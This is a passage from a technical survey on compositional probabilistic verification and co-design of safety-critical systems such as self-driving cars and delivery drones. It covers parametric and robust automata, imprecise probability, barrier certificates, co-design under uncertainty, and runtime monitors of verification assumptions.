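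- one unknown number that is the same throughout;
- a fixed number for each state, possibly different in different states;
- a number that may change at every step, even in response to what has already happened.

Suppose a component passes through the same state twice, and something bad happens only if it goes left the first time and right the second. It goes left with probability q, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If q is one fixed number, the probability of the bad outcome is q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. If q can change between visits, it could be 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, which raises the probability to 0.81.

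### One unknown number throughout

In a parametric automaton, the transition probabilities are formulas, such as p and 1 − p, in one or more unknowns. Choosing values for the unknowns fixes every probability in the system, and two components may share an unknown. The assume-guarantee rule also applies to these automata. If M₁ satisfies A for all values in a region R₁, and M₂ meets the second premise for all values in R₂, the combined system satisfies G for all values that lie in both regions. The circular rule applies as well.

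The result can be conservative. In one example with unknowns p and q, both premises hold when p is at most 0.1 and q is at most 1 − p. But the combined system meets its requirement for any q when p is at most 1/9, and for larger p when q is small enough.

Checking every value of the unknowns is much harder than checking one. Mertens and colleagues note that verification with known probabilities often takes polynomial time, whereas the parametric problem belongs to a class at least as hard as NP-hard problems. They therefore add a rule about monotonicity. If raising p can only raise the failure probability in each component, the same is true of the whole, and engineers need to check only the highest p. (The rule requires that no transition becomes impossible anywhere in the region.)

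Without monotonicity, checking only the ends of a range can miss the highest failure probability. In the same worked example, with q = 1 and one particular strategy, the failure probability is p − 0.9p². This is 0 at p = 0 and 0.1 at p = 1, but 0.28 near p = 0.56.

For components that share no actions, another rule gives a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ that one or both succeed. The rule multiplies the failure probabilities, which is sound here because the model has no shared cause of failure.

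The 2026 paper also fixes a flaw in the original rule for safety requirements, which are requirements that something bad never happens. The 2013 definition covered only infinite records of the relevant actions. If a component waits forever while another works, its record is finite, so the old definition counted this as a violation even though nothing bad had happened. Mertens and colleagues count a finite record as safe unless it contains the bad event.

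### Values that can change at every step

A robust automaton gives each transition a set of permitted distributions, and the analysis must allow for any choice from the set at every step. The assume-guarantee rule still works for safety requirements if the choice may depend on the whole history and every set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. A range of probabilities is convex, unlike a list of two separate values.

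The proof turns each corner of a permitted set of probabilities into an ordinary action, so choosing a probability becomes another nondeterministic choice. Sets defined by intervals have finitely many corners, so existing methods for ordinary automata can check the premises.

Combining two convex sets of probability distributions can produce a set that isn't convex. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle with a probability between 0 and 10%, and they fail independently in any given weather. If both rates are 10% in snow, which falls 10% of the time, and zero otherwise, each sensor misses 1% of obstacles overall and both miss 0.1% of the time. Sensors that were independent overall, with those same 1% rates, would both miss only 0.01% of the time. The mixture of snowy and clear conditions is therefore not a product of two permitted distributions, so it lies outside the combined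 set.

Mertens and colleagues solve this by adding all such mixtures to the combined model. The larger model is conservative, so its bounds also hold for the original. Redundancy still helps, because the worst joint miss rate is 10% × 10%, or 1%, and this bound also holds in snow. But the ranges must reach up to each sensor's miss rate in snow, and the misses must be independent once those rates are fixed.

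### Where the rule fails

**Gaps in the permitted values.** Suppose a camera's software has two modes. In glare, one mode reads too high 90% of the time and too low 10%, and the other does the reverse. The controller is equally likely to be in a state where only a high reading does harm or one where only a low reading does, so each kind of harm has probability at most 0.5. An analyst who checks the camera alone, using that 0.5 limit, finds a total probability of harm of at most 0.6, because in either mode one kind of reading has probability only 0.1. But if the mode can depend on the controller's state, the harmful reading can occur 90% of the time.

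Averaged over the controller's states, the camera reads too high half the time, which neither mode allows. Checking the full range from 0.1 to 0.9 would have included that case and rejected the premise. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this failure with the same two rates, but they overlook strategies in which the component stops half the time, and these strategies violate their example's second premise. The camera example shows that their conclusion is still right.

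**Values fixed separately for each state.** Their counterexample here is the component that must go left and then right. Analysed alone, it returns to the same state, so q is the same both times and the bad outcome has probability at most 0.25. In a larger system, its partner has moved on between the two visits, so the combined states differ. Each can then have its own fixed q, and the probability can reach 0.81. The component check supports a guarantee that the bad outcome is avoided at least 25% of the time, but the combined system may avoid it only 19% of the time.

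In a real car, for example, a camera's error rate at 40 metres may have one fixed value while the car cruises and another while it brakes, because braking tips the nose down and changes the camera's angle. A model of the camera alone, with distance as its only state, has the same error rate for both cases.

**The interval shortcut.** Many tools keep the combined model simple by giving each combined outcome its own probability range, calculated from the components' ranges. The contracts of Gössler and colleagues, described earlier, multiply endpoints in this way. Suppose one component moves to state s₁ with probability between 0.5 and 1, and the other moves to t₁ with probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The shortcut allows this combination:

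| Combined outcome | Range from the shortcut | A permitted choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ and t₁ | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s₁ and t₂ | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.05 |
| s₀ and t₁ | 0 to 0.45 | 0.05 |
| s₀ and t₂ | 0 to 0.45 | 0 |

The second component now reaches t₁ with probability 0.95, although its own limit is 0.9. If t₁ leads to the bad event, the component check guarantees at least a 10% chance of avoiding it, but the shortcut model gives only 5%. A bound calculated directly from the shortcut model is still valid, because the model is conservative. However, a guarantee proved with the assume-guarantee rule may not hold in that model.

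### Choosing a model for a measured error rate

When engineers test a camera and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, they usually assume that the failure rate is fixed but unknown. A parametric automaton models this best. If it takes too much computation to analyse, they can let the rate vary freely within the interval. This is safe because the rate may still stay constant, but it can be pessimistic, as the difference between 0.25 and 0.81 shows.

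Letting a probability vary within its range at each step often gives the same worst case as fixing it at one unknown value. If more misses are always worse, the worst case under both models is a miss rate at the top of the range at every step. The worst cases differ when the most harmful value changes over time, as with a bias that is dangerous in one direction early in an encounter and in the other direction later.

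Neither model helps if the range describes the wrong quantity. A large test might put the camera's overall miss rate between 4% and 6%. Even a model that lets the rate vary freely within that range doesn't cover the 75% miss rate in the earlier low-sun example. Engineers need to include the lighting in the model's state and give low sun its own range.

Mertens and colleagues have no implementation yet and describe most of their results for changing probabilities as negative. That seems a fair summary, though the positive result covers ordinary intervals and safety requirements, the case that matters most for a braking car.

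### Naming the unknowns

The same difficulty appears in programming languages that combine random draws with open choices, where the order of two seemingly unrelated steps can change the result. Suppose a camera always reads either too high or too low, nobody knows which, and a fair coin decides which kind of error is harmful. If the camera's bias is settled before the coin toss, the probability of harm is 50% either way, but if it can be settled afterwards, the probability can be anything from 0 to 100%.

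Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) study this problem in *Compositional imprecise probability*. Imprecise probability represents uncertainty with a set of possible distributions instead of a single one. The paper starts with two rules that programmers normally take for granted. Swapping two steps that don't use each other's results should change nothing, and a step that appears in both branches of an "if" can be moved before the "if".

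They then compare two programs that each toss a fair coin and produce red or green on heads, and red or blue on tails. In the first program, a single unknown choice determines whether both branches produce red or neither does, so the result is either certainly red, or green and blue with equal probability, or some mixture of these. In the second, each branch has its own unknown choice, so red and blue with equal probability is also possible. The programs therefore differ, but the two rules together imply that they are equal.

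They fix this by giving each unknown choice a name. Two steps use the same unknown value if they have the same name; otherwise their values can differ. Both rules then hold without making the programs equal. A name serves much the same purpose as a shared parameter in the work of Mertens and colleagues.

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composing programs with named choices gives a set of distributions that is never wider, and sometimes narrower, than the set given by the older method, which does not track which choices were the same. They also prove that treating any more programs as equal would mean losing either the rules or the correct sets of distributions. Their language is deliberately small, without loops or recursion, so it is a foundation for a verification tool rather than a finished one. The practical lesson is that a specification should name every unknown error rate and reuse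 that name wherever the same rate applies.

### Components that take turns

*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) deals with components that run one after another, unlike the parallel components discussed so far. A Markov decision process (MDP) is close to a probabilistic automaton. In a string diagram, each MDP is a box with entrances and exits, and wires show where each exit leads, possibly back to an earlier box.

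This resembles the scenario summaries of Watson and colleagues, in which one table recorded the probability of ending in each state. Open choices make a single table insufficient. Suppose a car crossing a junction can use one of two strategies:

| Strategy | Leaves by exit A | Leaves by exit B | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assertive | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Flexible | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the road after A is safe with probability 0.9 and the road after B with probability 0.5, the assertive strategy succeeds 83.5% of the time and the flexible one 74%. If the two probabilities are swapped, the figures are 49.5% and 66%. An analyst who doesn't yet know what follows the junction therefore has to keep both strategies.

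A Pareto curve is the set of strategies that no other strategy beats on every exit. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) uses these curves to summarize the boxes. This saves the most computation when the same box appears many times, because one analysis covers every copy. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) checks whether a strategy can make a chosen event recur forever with probability 1. This is useful for a delivery robot that must keep returning to its charger, but it doesn't give the probability of a collision.

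String diagrams assume that boxes affect one another only through their entrances and exits, as with a junction followed by a motorway. A camera and a controller that are active at the same time violate this assumption, so they would have to share a box, and state explosion could return inside it.

### Continuous states

A car's gap and speed are real numbers, and dividing them into finitely many states loses accuracy. A barrier certificate avoids the division. It is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at most γ at the start and is at least λ wherever the system is unsafe. If the expected value of B rises by at most c per step, whatever the current state, then

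P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ (γ + cT) / λ.

To build B from parts, an analyst finds a function for each component and bounds how much the components disturb each other. For two components, the conditions are

E[next B₁] ≤ κ₁B₁ + ρ₁B₂ + c₁ and E[next B₂] ≤ κ₂B₂ + ρ₂B₁ + c₂.

Here κ is the share of a component's own deviation that remains after one step, ρ is the share it picks up from the other component, and c is what noise adds. A weighted sum of B₁ and B₂ works as a certificate for the whole system if

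ρ₁ρ₂ ≤ (1 − κ₁)(1 − κ₂).

This is a small-gain condition, which requires disturbances passed around the loop to die out at least as fast as they build up. Let B₁ measure how far the car's speed is from its planned value and B₂ how far the tracked distance is from the true one, scaled so that a value of 1 in either is dangerous. If each keeps 80% of its own deviation per step and picks up 10% of the other's, the condition holds because the product of the couplings (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) is less than the product of the decay rates (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). With 30% coupling it fails, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is more than 0.04. With 10% coupling, if both deviations start at zero and noise adds 10⁻⁴ per step in total, the risk is at most 0.1% over 10 steps and at most 10% over 1,000 steps.

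A stochastic simulation function applies the same idea to the difference between a detailed model and a simpler one. It bounds the probability that their outputs drift more than a distance ε apart within T steps. The analyst then enlarges the danger zone by ε, computes the probability that the simple model enters it, and adds the bound on drift. Simulation functions for separate components combine under similar small-gain conditions.

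These methods can handle very large networks when the coupling is weak and regular. A common demonstration is temperature control in a simulated ring of 1,000 rooms, each exchanging heat only with its neighbours. A car has far fewer components, but they are less alike and more strongly coupled.

The sum above is valid even if the components' noise is dependent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. However, each inequality must hold in every state and after every history. Engineers can often derive such an inequality for brakes from physics, but for a learned camera they would have to estimate it from images, which would establish it only on average.

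## Choosing components when their performance is uncertain

The methods described so far assess a finished design. Before that, engineers must choose the parts, usually from data sheets whose figures are approximate. The choices affect one another. For example, a more accurate camera may need a faster computer, which needs a bigger battery, which makes the vehicle heavier. Monotone co-design is a mathematical theory for making such choices together. Andrea Censi introduced it in 2015, and Gioele Zardini developed it further in a 2023 doctoral thesis.

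### Design problems and their connections

Co-design describes a component by what it provides, called functionality, and what it consumes, called resources. A design problem is the set of pairs (f, r) for which resources r are enough to provide functionality f. The set must be monotone:

if (f, r) is feasible, f′ ≤ f and r′ ≥ r, then (f′, r′) is feasible.

For example, if 1 kilogram of battery can store 100 watt-hours, then 2 kilograms can store 80 watt-hours. Some values cannot be ranked. Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design*, use weather as an example. A clear night and a foggy day are difficult for a camera in different ways, so neither counts as harder.

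In an invented example, a small delivery robot's sensor software must process 20 images a second to detect obstacles at 40 metres. A computer that can do this draws 30 watts, including the camera's power. The software and the computer are in series, because the software uses the processing that the computer provides. In general, (f, r) is feasible for two components in series if, for some intermediate value q, (f, q) is feasible for the first and (q, r) is feasible for the second. Here q is 20 images a second, so the pair can detect obstacles at 40 metres using 30 watts.

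Components in parallel, such as a radio next to the camera, don't interact, so the combination provides everything each one provides and needs everything each one needs.

Feedback means that a system consumes something it also provides. The robot's battery powers the motors that carry the battery. Suppose that each kilogram of battery takes another 20 watts to carry and stores 100 watt-hours. For a two-hour trip, a battery of m kilograms must satisfy

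100m ≥ 2 × (30 + 20m),

so it must weigh at least 1 kilogram. An engineer who forgot the battery's own weight would choose 0.6. For a five-hour trip the condition becomes 100m ≥ 150 + 100m, which no battery can meet.

Engineers usually fix the functionality and look for the smallest resources that can provide it. When they care about both cost and weight, they may find several designs, none of which beats another on both.

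An error budget also fits this framework, because the union bound is monotone. Suppose the braking car may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. A $100 camera fails with probability at most 9 × 10⁻⁴, and a $200 camera with probability at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. Brakes that fail with probability at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ cost $300, and brakes that fail with probability at most 10⁻⁴ cost $350. The cheapest pair within the error budget is the $100 camera with the $350 brakes, for a total of $450.

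### Ranges, distributions and parameters

The oldest way to include uncertainty in co-design is to give each component a best and a worst case. Suppose the robot's camera and computer draw between 27 and 33 watts, and the battery stores between 90 and 110 watt-hours per kilogram. Because every connection is monotone, engineers can bound the whole system with two calculations, one with every component at its best and one with every component at its worst. The battery must weigh 0.77 kilograms in the best case and 1.32 kilograms in the worst. The inputs vary by only 10%, but the worst case is 32% above the original 1 kilogram because of the feedback.

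Unlike a range, a distribution over design problems shows how likely the extreme values are. It treats the component as a random draw from many possible ones, each with its own set of feasible pairs. Suppose the camera's heater raises consumption to 33 watts on 10% of trips, and the battery stores only 90 watt-hours per kilogram, instead of 100, on 10% of trips. Engineers can then calculate how likely a battery of a given weight is to be sufficient. A 1.2-kilogram battery is enough unless both problems occur together, so it is enough on 99% of trips if the problems are independent.

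*On Composable and Parametric Uncertainty in Systems Co-Design* (Huang, Furter and Zardini, 2025) adds parameters, so that the distribution can depend on a design choice or an outside condition. One example is the choice of material for a soft robot arm. A flexible material needs less force to move, but a stiff one helps the controller resist disturbances, so a stiffer material is neither better nor worse for the whole robot. Engineers can treat stiffness as a parameter of both components and give each material a distribution of stiffness values, because manufacturing varies.

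Huang and Zardini allow these distributions to describe manufacturing differences, changing weather, the varying performance of software, or limited knowledge. The calculation is the same in each case, but the meaning of the result depends on what the distribution describes. If a distribution expresses an engineer's belief about an untested camera, the system probability is also a belief and does not satisfy the definition of soundness given at the start.

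### What the category theory adds

Each kind of uncertainty needs a proof that components still connect consistently. For instance, joining the software to the computer and then adding the battery should give the same result as joining the computer to the battery first. *Composable Uncertainty in Symmetric Monoidal Categories for Design Problems* (Furter, Huang and Zardini, 2026) provides one construction that covers several kinds of uncertainty, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose in general.

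The construction needs a rule for turning two uncertain components into one uncertain pair. The ordinary connection then applies to each possible pair:

| Kind of uncertainty | How two components form a pair |
| --- | --- |
| Set of possibilities | Every combination |
| Range | Worst with worst, best with best |
| Distribution | Every combination, with the probabilities multiplied |

The rule must satisfy the conditions of a symmetric monoidal monad. For example, it must give the same result whichever of the two components it takes first, and it must connect components with no uncertainty exactly as before. Any kind of uncertainty that meets the conditions works with series, parallel and feedback connections, and can depend on parameters. Engineers can therefore draw a system once, analyse it with ranges, and switch to distributions when they have more data. The construction doesn't improve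 the data or speed up the calculations.

Continuous distributions proved harder to handle than expected. Ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities only to a specified list of events, so connecting components must never require the probability of an event that isn't on the list. Huang and colleagues (2025) built the list from events such as "the component is at least this good", as did Furter, Huang and Zardini in the 2025 version of their category-theory paper. According to the 2026 version of that paper, this approach fails for some design problems with continuous quantities.

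Huang and Zardini prove that no list can work for all design problems. They instead fix a source of random numbers and specify how those numbers may generate components. The mistake should not affect calculations based on a finite number of samples, including those in the drone study below.

### Choosing before or after the performance is known

Suppose a drone needs a battery that stores 150 watt-hours, lasts for 1,000 charging cycles and weighs at most 2 kilograms. Huang and Zardini give typical figures for eight battery technologies. If the cost is simply the price of all the batteries the drone wears out, three of them compare as follows:

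| Technology | Weight | Cycles per battery | Batteries needed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithium cobalt oxide (LCO) | 0.77 kg | 750 | 2 | $106 |
| Nickel-metal hydride (NiMH) | 1.50 kg | 500 | 2 | $88 |
| Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) | 1.67 kg | 1,500 | 1 | $100 |

On these figures, NiMH is the better choice because it is lighter and cheaper than LFP. But if NiMH batteries last even slightly less than 500 cycles, the drone needs a third one and the cost rises to $132. If they are as likely to fall short of 500 cycles as to reach it, NiMH costs $110 on average, so an engineer who must choose now should pick LFP.

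An engineer who can find out the true cycle life first will do better, by buying NiMH if it lasts long enough and LFP if it doesn't. The average cost is then $94. In general,

E[min(c₁, c₂)] ≤ min(E[c₁], E[c₂]),

where c₁ and c₂ are the uncertain costs of two options and E is the average. The left side is the cost of choosing afterwards and the right side the cost of choosing beforehand. Waiting therefore never costs more on average, as long as the information is free.

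Best and worst cases can hide this difference. The cheapest option costs $88 in the best case and $100 in the worst, but only because it changes from NiMH to LFP. An engineer who sees "$88 to $100" and orders NiMH may pay $132. Huang and Zardini give a similar warning about their drone. In the best case, the cheapest way to carry 2.5 kilograms combines the smallest actuator (the part that provides lift) with an LCO battery, but that drone may not be able to carry the load in the worst case.

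Choosing afterwards also assumes that engineers learn the true performance, whereas a test gives them only an estimate. Suppose they test ten cameras, each of which fails slightly more often than the permitted 1 in 1,000. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them passes. If they buy a camera that passed, they can't claim 95% confidence that it meets the limit. The union bound lets them claim this if they test each camera to 99.5% confidence, which takes 5,296 tests without a failure.

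### The drone study

Huang and colleagues and Huang and Zardini both apply the theory to a delivery drone. Given the number, distance and frequency of deliveries, they look for the lowest lifetime cost at each payload. The options are eight battery technologies and three actuators, which makes 24 combinations. The sensors and software are fixed, and they use more power as the drone flies faster. An actuator needs p₀ + p₁L² watts to provide a lift of L newtons:

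| Actuator | Weight | Cost | p₀ | p₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 g | $50 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 100 g | $100 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 150 g | $150 | 3 | 1.5 |

Actuator 3 is heavier and more expensive than actuator 2, uses more power, and is no faster. At these typical values, the choice is therefore between actuators 1 and 2.

In the 2025 study, the uncertain battery and actuator figures follow normal distributions, each with a 90% chance of falling within 10% of its typical value. The engineer chooses the battery technology beforehand and the actuator afterwards. With 1,000 random samples for each case, NiMH has the lowest average cost at low payloads, but its costs vary more and are occasionally very high. At a payload of 1.3 kilograms, its cost distribution has several peaks, although each input distribution has only one. A likely reason is that replacement batteries must be bought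 whole, as in the example above.

The 2026 study narrows the uncertainty to 5% and compares three procedures. The engineer either chooses both parts beforehand, chooses the actuator and tests it before choosing the battery, or chooses both after seeing every figure. In all three, the battery's weight can still change at the end. Choosing later cut the average cost substantially at some payloads, especially near the limit of what the drone could carry, but the highest costs did not always fall, and some rose.

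If the engineer knows everything and always picks the cheapest combination, no outcome can get worse. The increases must therefore come from choices made with partial information, or from random variation between samples. The selection rule may contribute, because it picks the option most likely to be cheapest and ignores how much that option costs when it isn't. If NiMH had a 60% chance of lasting 500 cycles, the rule would choose it over LFP, even though NiMH would cost about $106 on average, compared with $100 for LFP.

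Huang and Zardini also combine the ranges into a guarantee for the whole drone. There are 30 uncertain figures, three for each battery and two for each actuator, and each has a 90% chance of lying within its range. If they are independent, the chance that all 30 do is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. The lifetime cost is therefore only guaranteed to lie within the combined range with a probability of at least 4.2%, although over 90% of the sampled costs did.

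The guarantee is so low partly because it requires every battery and actuator to be within its range, including those the engineer doesn't buy. A single combination involves only five figures, so its guarantee is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Widening each range from 5% to about 9% would raise the full guarantee to 90%. The union bound gives almost the same width without assuming independence, so there is little reason to assume it here.

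The figure of over 90% is an estimate from samples. Huang and Zardini leave bounds on the sampling error to future work, but engineers could already calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound because the samples are independent. The bound would apply to the model of the drone, including its assumed distributions.

### When components share a cause

The rule for distributions multiplies probabilities, which treats the components as independent. In the robot example, freezing weather could both switch on the camera's heater and reduce the battery's capacity. If it is the only cause of either problem, and 10% of trips take place in freezing weather, the two problems always occur together:

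| Battery weight | Enough, if the problems are independent | Enough, if both come from freezing weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 kg | 81% of trips | 90% |
| 1.1 kg | 90% | 90% |
| 1.2 kg | 99% | 90% |
| 1.32 kg | 100% | 100% |

An engineer who assumed independence and therefore chose 1.2 kilograms would expect the battery to run out on 1% of trips, but it would run out on 10%.

To correct this, Huang and Zardini recommend making the shared condition, such as temperature, a common parameter of both components. The calculation then treats each temperature separately, as in the earlier example of two sensors in snow, and gives the results in the last column of the table. Naming an unknown choice in Liell-Cock and Staton's programming language serves the same purpose.

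Engineers must again identify the shared cause first, and they need data on how common it is and how each component performs under it. If they forget temperature, the calculation still produces an answer, and they cannot tell from that answer that anything is missing. The dependence bounds described earlier are safer when causes are unknown. With these bounds, engineers can show that a 1.2-kilogram battery is enough on at least 90% of trips, however the problems are related. Ranges are also safe, because combining the worst cases covers every form of dependence.

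Independence matters most when engineers can choose after testing, since each extra option then acts as a backup. Suppose two suppliers are each developing a camera, and each camera has a 5% chance of missing its specification. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.25%. If the suppliers trained their networks on the same images, that chance could be as high as 5%, in which case the second camera would be useless as a backup.

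### Searching with contracts

In *Quantitative Verification and Design Space Exploration under Uncertainty with Parametric Stochastic Contracts*, Oh, Lora and Nuzzo (2022) search for component values that satisfy a given probabilistic requirement. They write parametric stochastic contracts in Stochastic Signal Temporal Logic, which Li and colleagues also use. They leave some numbers in the contracts open and measure numerically how well a contract holds.

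The search has two levels. The upper level varies the design parameters, and the lower level solves the verification problem for them. The algorithm divides the possible parameter values into regions, looks for regions where the requirement holds, and picks the best values within them. Oh, Lora and Nuzzo demonstrate it on a perception system with several sensors and on automatic cruise control.

For a simple case, take the earlier requirement of a 5-metre gap with probability 0.999 at each step. For a normally distributed gap with average μ and standard deviation σ, it becomes

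μ ≥ 5 + 3.09σ.

The earlier example fixed σ at 1 metre, which gave an average gap of 8.1 metres. A cheaper camera with σ = 2 metres requires an average gap of 11.2 metres. Every acceptable combination lies above this line, and the engineer can look there for the best compromise between camera price and gap length.

This method tests a requirement on behaviour over time, which the co-design models above do not, but co-design makes it easier to weigh several goals at once. Huang and Zardini argue that contracts focus on meeting a specification, and that existing methods for minimising cost with contracts handle only one objective.

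Markov models can address both concerns. *Designing Robust Software Systems through Parametric Markov Chain Synthesis* (Calinescu, Češka et al., 2017) describes how to search for software designs that meet strict requirements, offer the best available trade-offs and tolerate changes in the system's parameters. *Parameter synthesis for Markov models* (Junges, Ábrahám et al., 2024) covers models in which some probabilities, such as failure rates, are unknown. But engineers first need a Markov model of the system's behaviour, which may be too large to analyse for a car with many components.

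### What still needs verification

Neither co-design nor parametric contracts can show that the chosen car is safe with a learned camera in its control loop. The drone's design problem relates quantities such as weight, power and cost, but does not model how the drone behaves during a flight. A similar model of the braking car would treat two cameras as identical if they had the same price, power consumption and 1% error rate. But as the earlier low-sun example showed, a camera whose errors come in runs can be far more dangerous than one whose errors are independent.

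Oh, Lora, and Nuzzo cover behaviour over time, but only for a limited period and for certain kinds of random systems. Someone still has to show that the camera's errors follow the assumed model on the road.

Engineers could use a verified collision probability as one of the quantities in a design problem, but that probability applies to a complete car, because the camera's errors depend on how the controller and brakes behave. Five cameras, four controllers and three sets of brakes make 60 cars, each with its own loop to verify. It is more practical to use co-design to rule out the cars that are too heavy, too expensive or short of power, and then verify the few that remain. If none passes, the engineers have to tighten the component requirements and search again.

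## Keeping the bound valid after deployment

Every bound so far depends on data or assumptions that may no longer fit once the car is in use, for example because winter arrives, grit scratches the lens, or the manufacturer starts selling in a country with different lorries. The proof is then still correct, but it no longer applies to the conditions the car is in. Engineers can test whether the old model covers new conditions before the car enters them, and monitors can check for signs that an assumption has failed while the car is driving.

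### Checking an old model against a new environment

Peper and colleagues developed a method for use before the car enters a new environment. They treat the controller and the car's dynamics as known exactly, so all the uncertainty lies in sensing and perception. The method has three steps:

1. Using data from the original environment, build an interval Markov model that contains the true system with confidence 1 − α.
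2. Use a model checker to find 1 − β, the lowest probability of safe behaviour that the model allows.
3. Using data from the new environment, calculate 1 − γ, the probability that the system in that environment also lies within the model's intervals.

The first two steps give a nested guarantee:

P( P(a run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is over runs, and the outer one is over the datasets the engineers might have collected, as in the soundness definition at the start. The third step gives a statement of the same form about the new environment, with γ in place of α. The original confidence is no longer needed because this step compares the new environment directly with the intervals, whether or not the intervals were correct for the old one.

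However, the outer probability is frequentist in the first guarantee, as in that definition, and Bayesian in the second, where it is a degree of belief about one environment, given one dataset and a prior. Peper and colleagues write both as probabilities over datasets, but their calculation supports only the Bayesian reading for the second.

Suppose the model allows the braking car's camera to miss a vehicle at 40 metres up to 2% of the time. In the first week of winter, the camera misses 2 of 300 vehicles at that distance. If every miss rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the winter rate is within the limit is 94%. With 6 misses, exactly 2% of the images, it would be only 40%. With no winter images it would be 2%, so a lack of data doesn't count as agreement with the model. Someone using a significance test could mistake a lack of data for agreement, because the test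 rarely rejects anything when there is little data.

To get a single figure for the next encounter, an engineer has to add the two uncertainties, β and γ. If β is 0.1% and γ is 6%, the probability of a collision is at most about 6.1%, because nothing is known about the car's behaviour outside the model. To meet a threshold of 10⁻³, γ would also have to be below 10⁻³, which requires far more winter data.

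A smaller α widens the intervals, so the new environment is more likely to fit inside them, but the model then allows worse behaviour and the guaranteed safety falls.

### What the experiments showed

In the first experiment, a simulated agent must come within 2 units of a waypoint in under 100 steps without hitting the walls just beyond it. Its estimate of the waypoint's position becomes less noisy as it approaches. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was 69% when the agent started in the far corner and 84% when it started close to the waypoint. In the original environment the agent succeeded in every test run, so the bound is very loose.

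The guarantee is also sensitive to tile size. In a separate test, it rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide. The 99.98% is hard to reconcile with the 69% to 84% above, which also came from half-unit tiles and the same α.

To simulate a changed environment, the team added a constant offset to the position estimates:

| Environment | Actual success rate | Calculated probability of fitting the model |
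| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, four datasets | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Offset of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| Offset of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| Offset of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The method separated the original environment from all ten shifted ones, but the shifts were drastic, and the agent failed about half the time or more in them. The team left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because it could not tell whether those environments fell outside the model. A manufacturer would most need help with such cases, because a car failing half the time would be obvious without a statistical test.

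The second experiment used Mountain Car, the hill-climbing problem described earlier. The verified success probability was 99.91% from two starting states, but in both the car was already moving fast near the top, only a few steps from the goal. The new data came from images with the same amount of noise as the originals, so this experiment did not test a changed environment.

The figures in the last column of the table also can't serve as γ, the outer probability in the guarantee. The theorem needs the probability that every state's error rates lie within their intervals, but the experiments report the median probability over states, because states with few observations would otherwise drag the result down. Suppose the data covered only 40 tiles, with a median of 78%. At least 20 tiles would then have a probability of 78% or less, and since the method treats the tiles as independent, the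 probability that the error rates for all 40 lie within their intervals would be under 1%. The median is still useful as a warning signal.

The first step has a similar gap, because the published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within one tile but not among the tiles. The union bound requires about 99.99% confidence in each tile to give 95% confidence in all 576 at once, which widens the intervals. More data could close both gaps, as could checking only the states that contribute most to the risk, which Peper and colleagues propose as future work.

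### Monitoring assumptions while driving

Conditions can change after an environment passes the test, for example when a blizzard arrives. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues therefore check a proof's assumptions while the system is running (*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, 2022). They first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula for which combination of them is enough for safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it currently holds. A function combines these estimates according to the formula.

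Suppose the braking car is safe if the air is clear and the road is dry. One monitor estimates the probability of clear air at 0.95, and another estimates the probability of a dry road at 0.90. If the two conditions are independent, both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If safety instead required only one of two independent sensors to work, with the same two probabilities, the probability of safety would be 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.995.

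As with component bounds, independence matters mainly in the second case, where a shared cause such as snow could reduce the 0.995 to 0.95.

Raw monitor outputs are often badly calibrated, so Ruchkin and colleagues adjust each one using past cases in which they know whether the assumption held. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest remaining errors of two monitors, M₁ and M₂. For the product M₁M₂, and all but very inaccurate monitors, they prove that the average calibration error is at most

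√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, that is about 14 percentage points.

For safety, overstatement matters more than the average error. When the product equals x, and x is larger than both errors, the true probability that both assumptions hold is at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂).

An output of 0.9 then guarantees only 72%. Even with perfect monitors, the product could overstate by up to 25 percentage points under this bound, because an output of 0.5 guarantees only 25%.

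The same conditions give a tighter bound. Among cases where the product is x, the average of M₁ times the average of M₂ is at least x, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The product of two perfect monitors therefore never overstates the probability that both assumptions hold, and the product of imperfect ones overstates it by at most e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂. This raises the guarantee for an output of 0.9 from 72% to 80%. Both bounds require the two assumptions to be independent once the product is known, and each monitor to contain all the relevant information about its own assumption.

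A limit on how much the monitors overstate the probability that the assumptions hold also limits how much they overstate the probability of safety, because the proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold. A limit on average error carries over only if runs that violate the assumptions are usually unsafe. Otherwise the monitors raise alarms over harmless conditions.

### Two case studies

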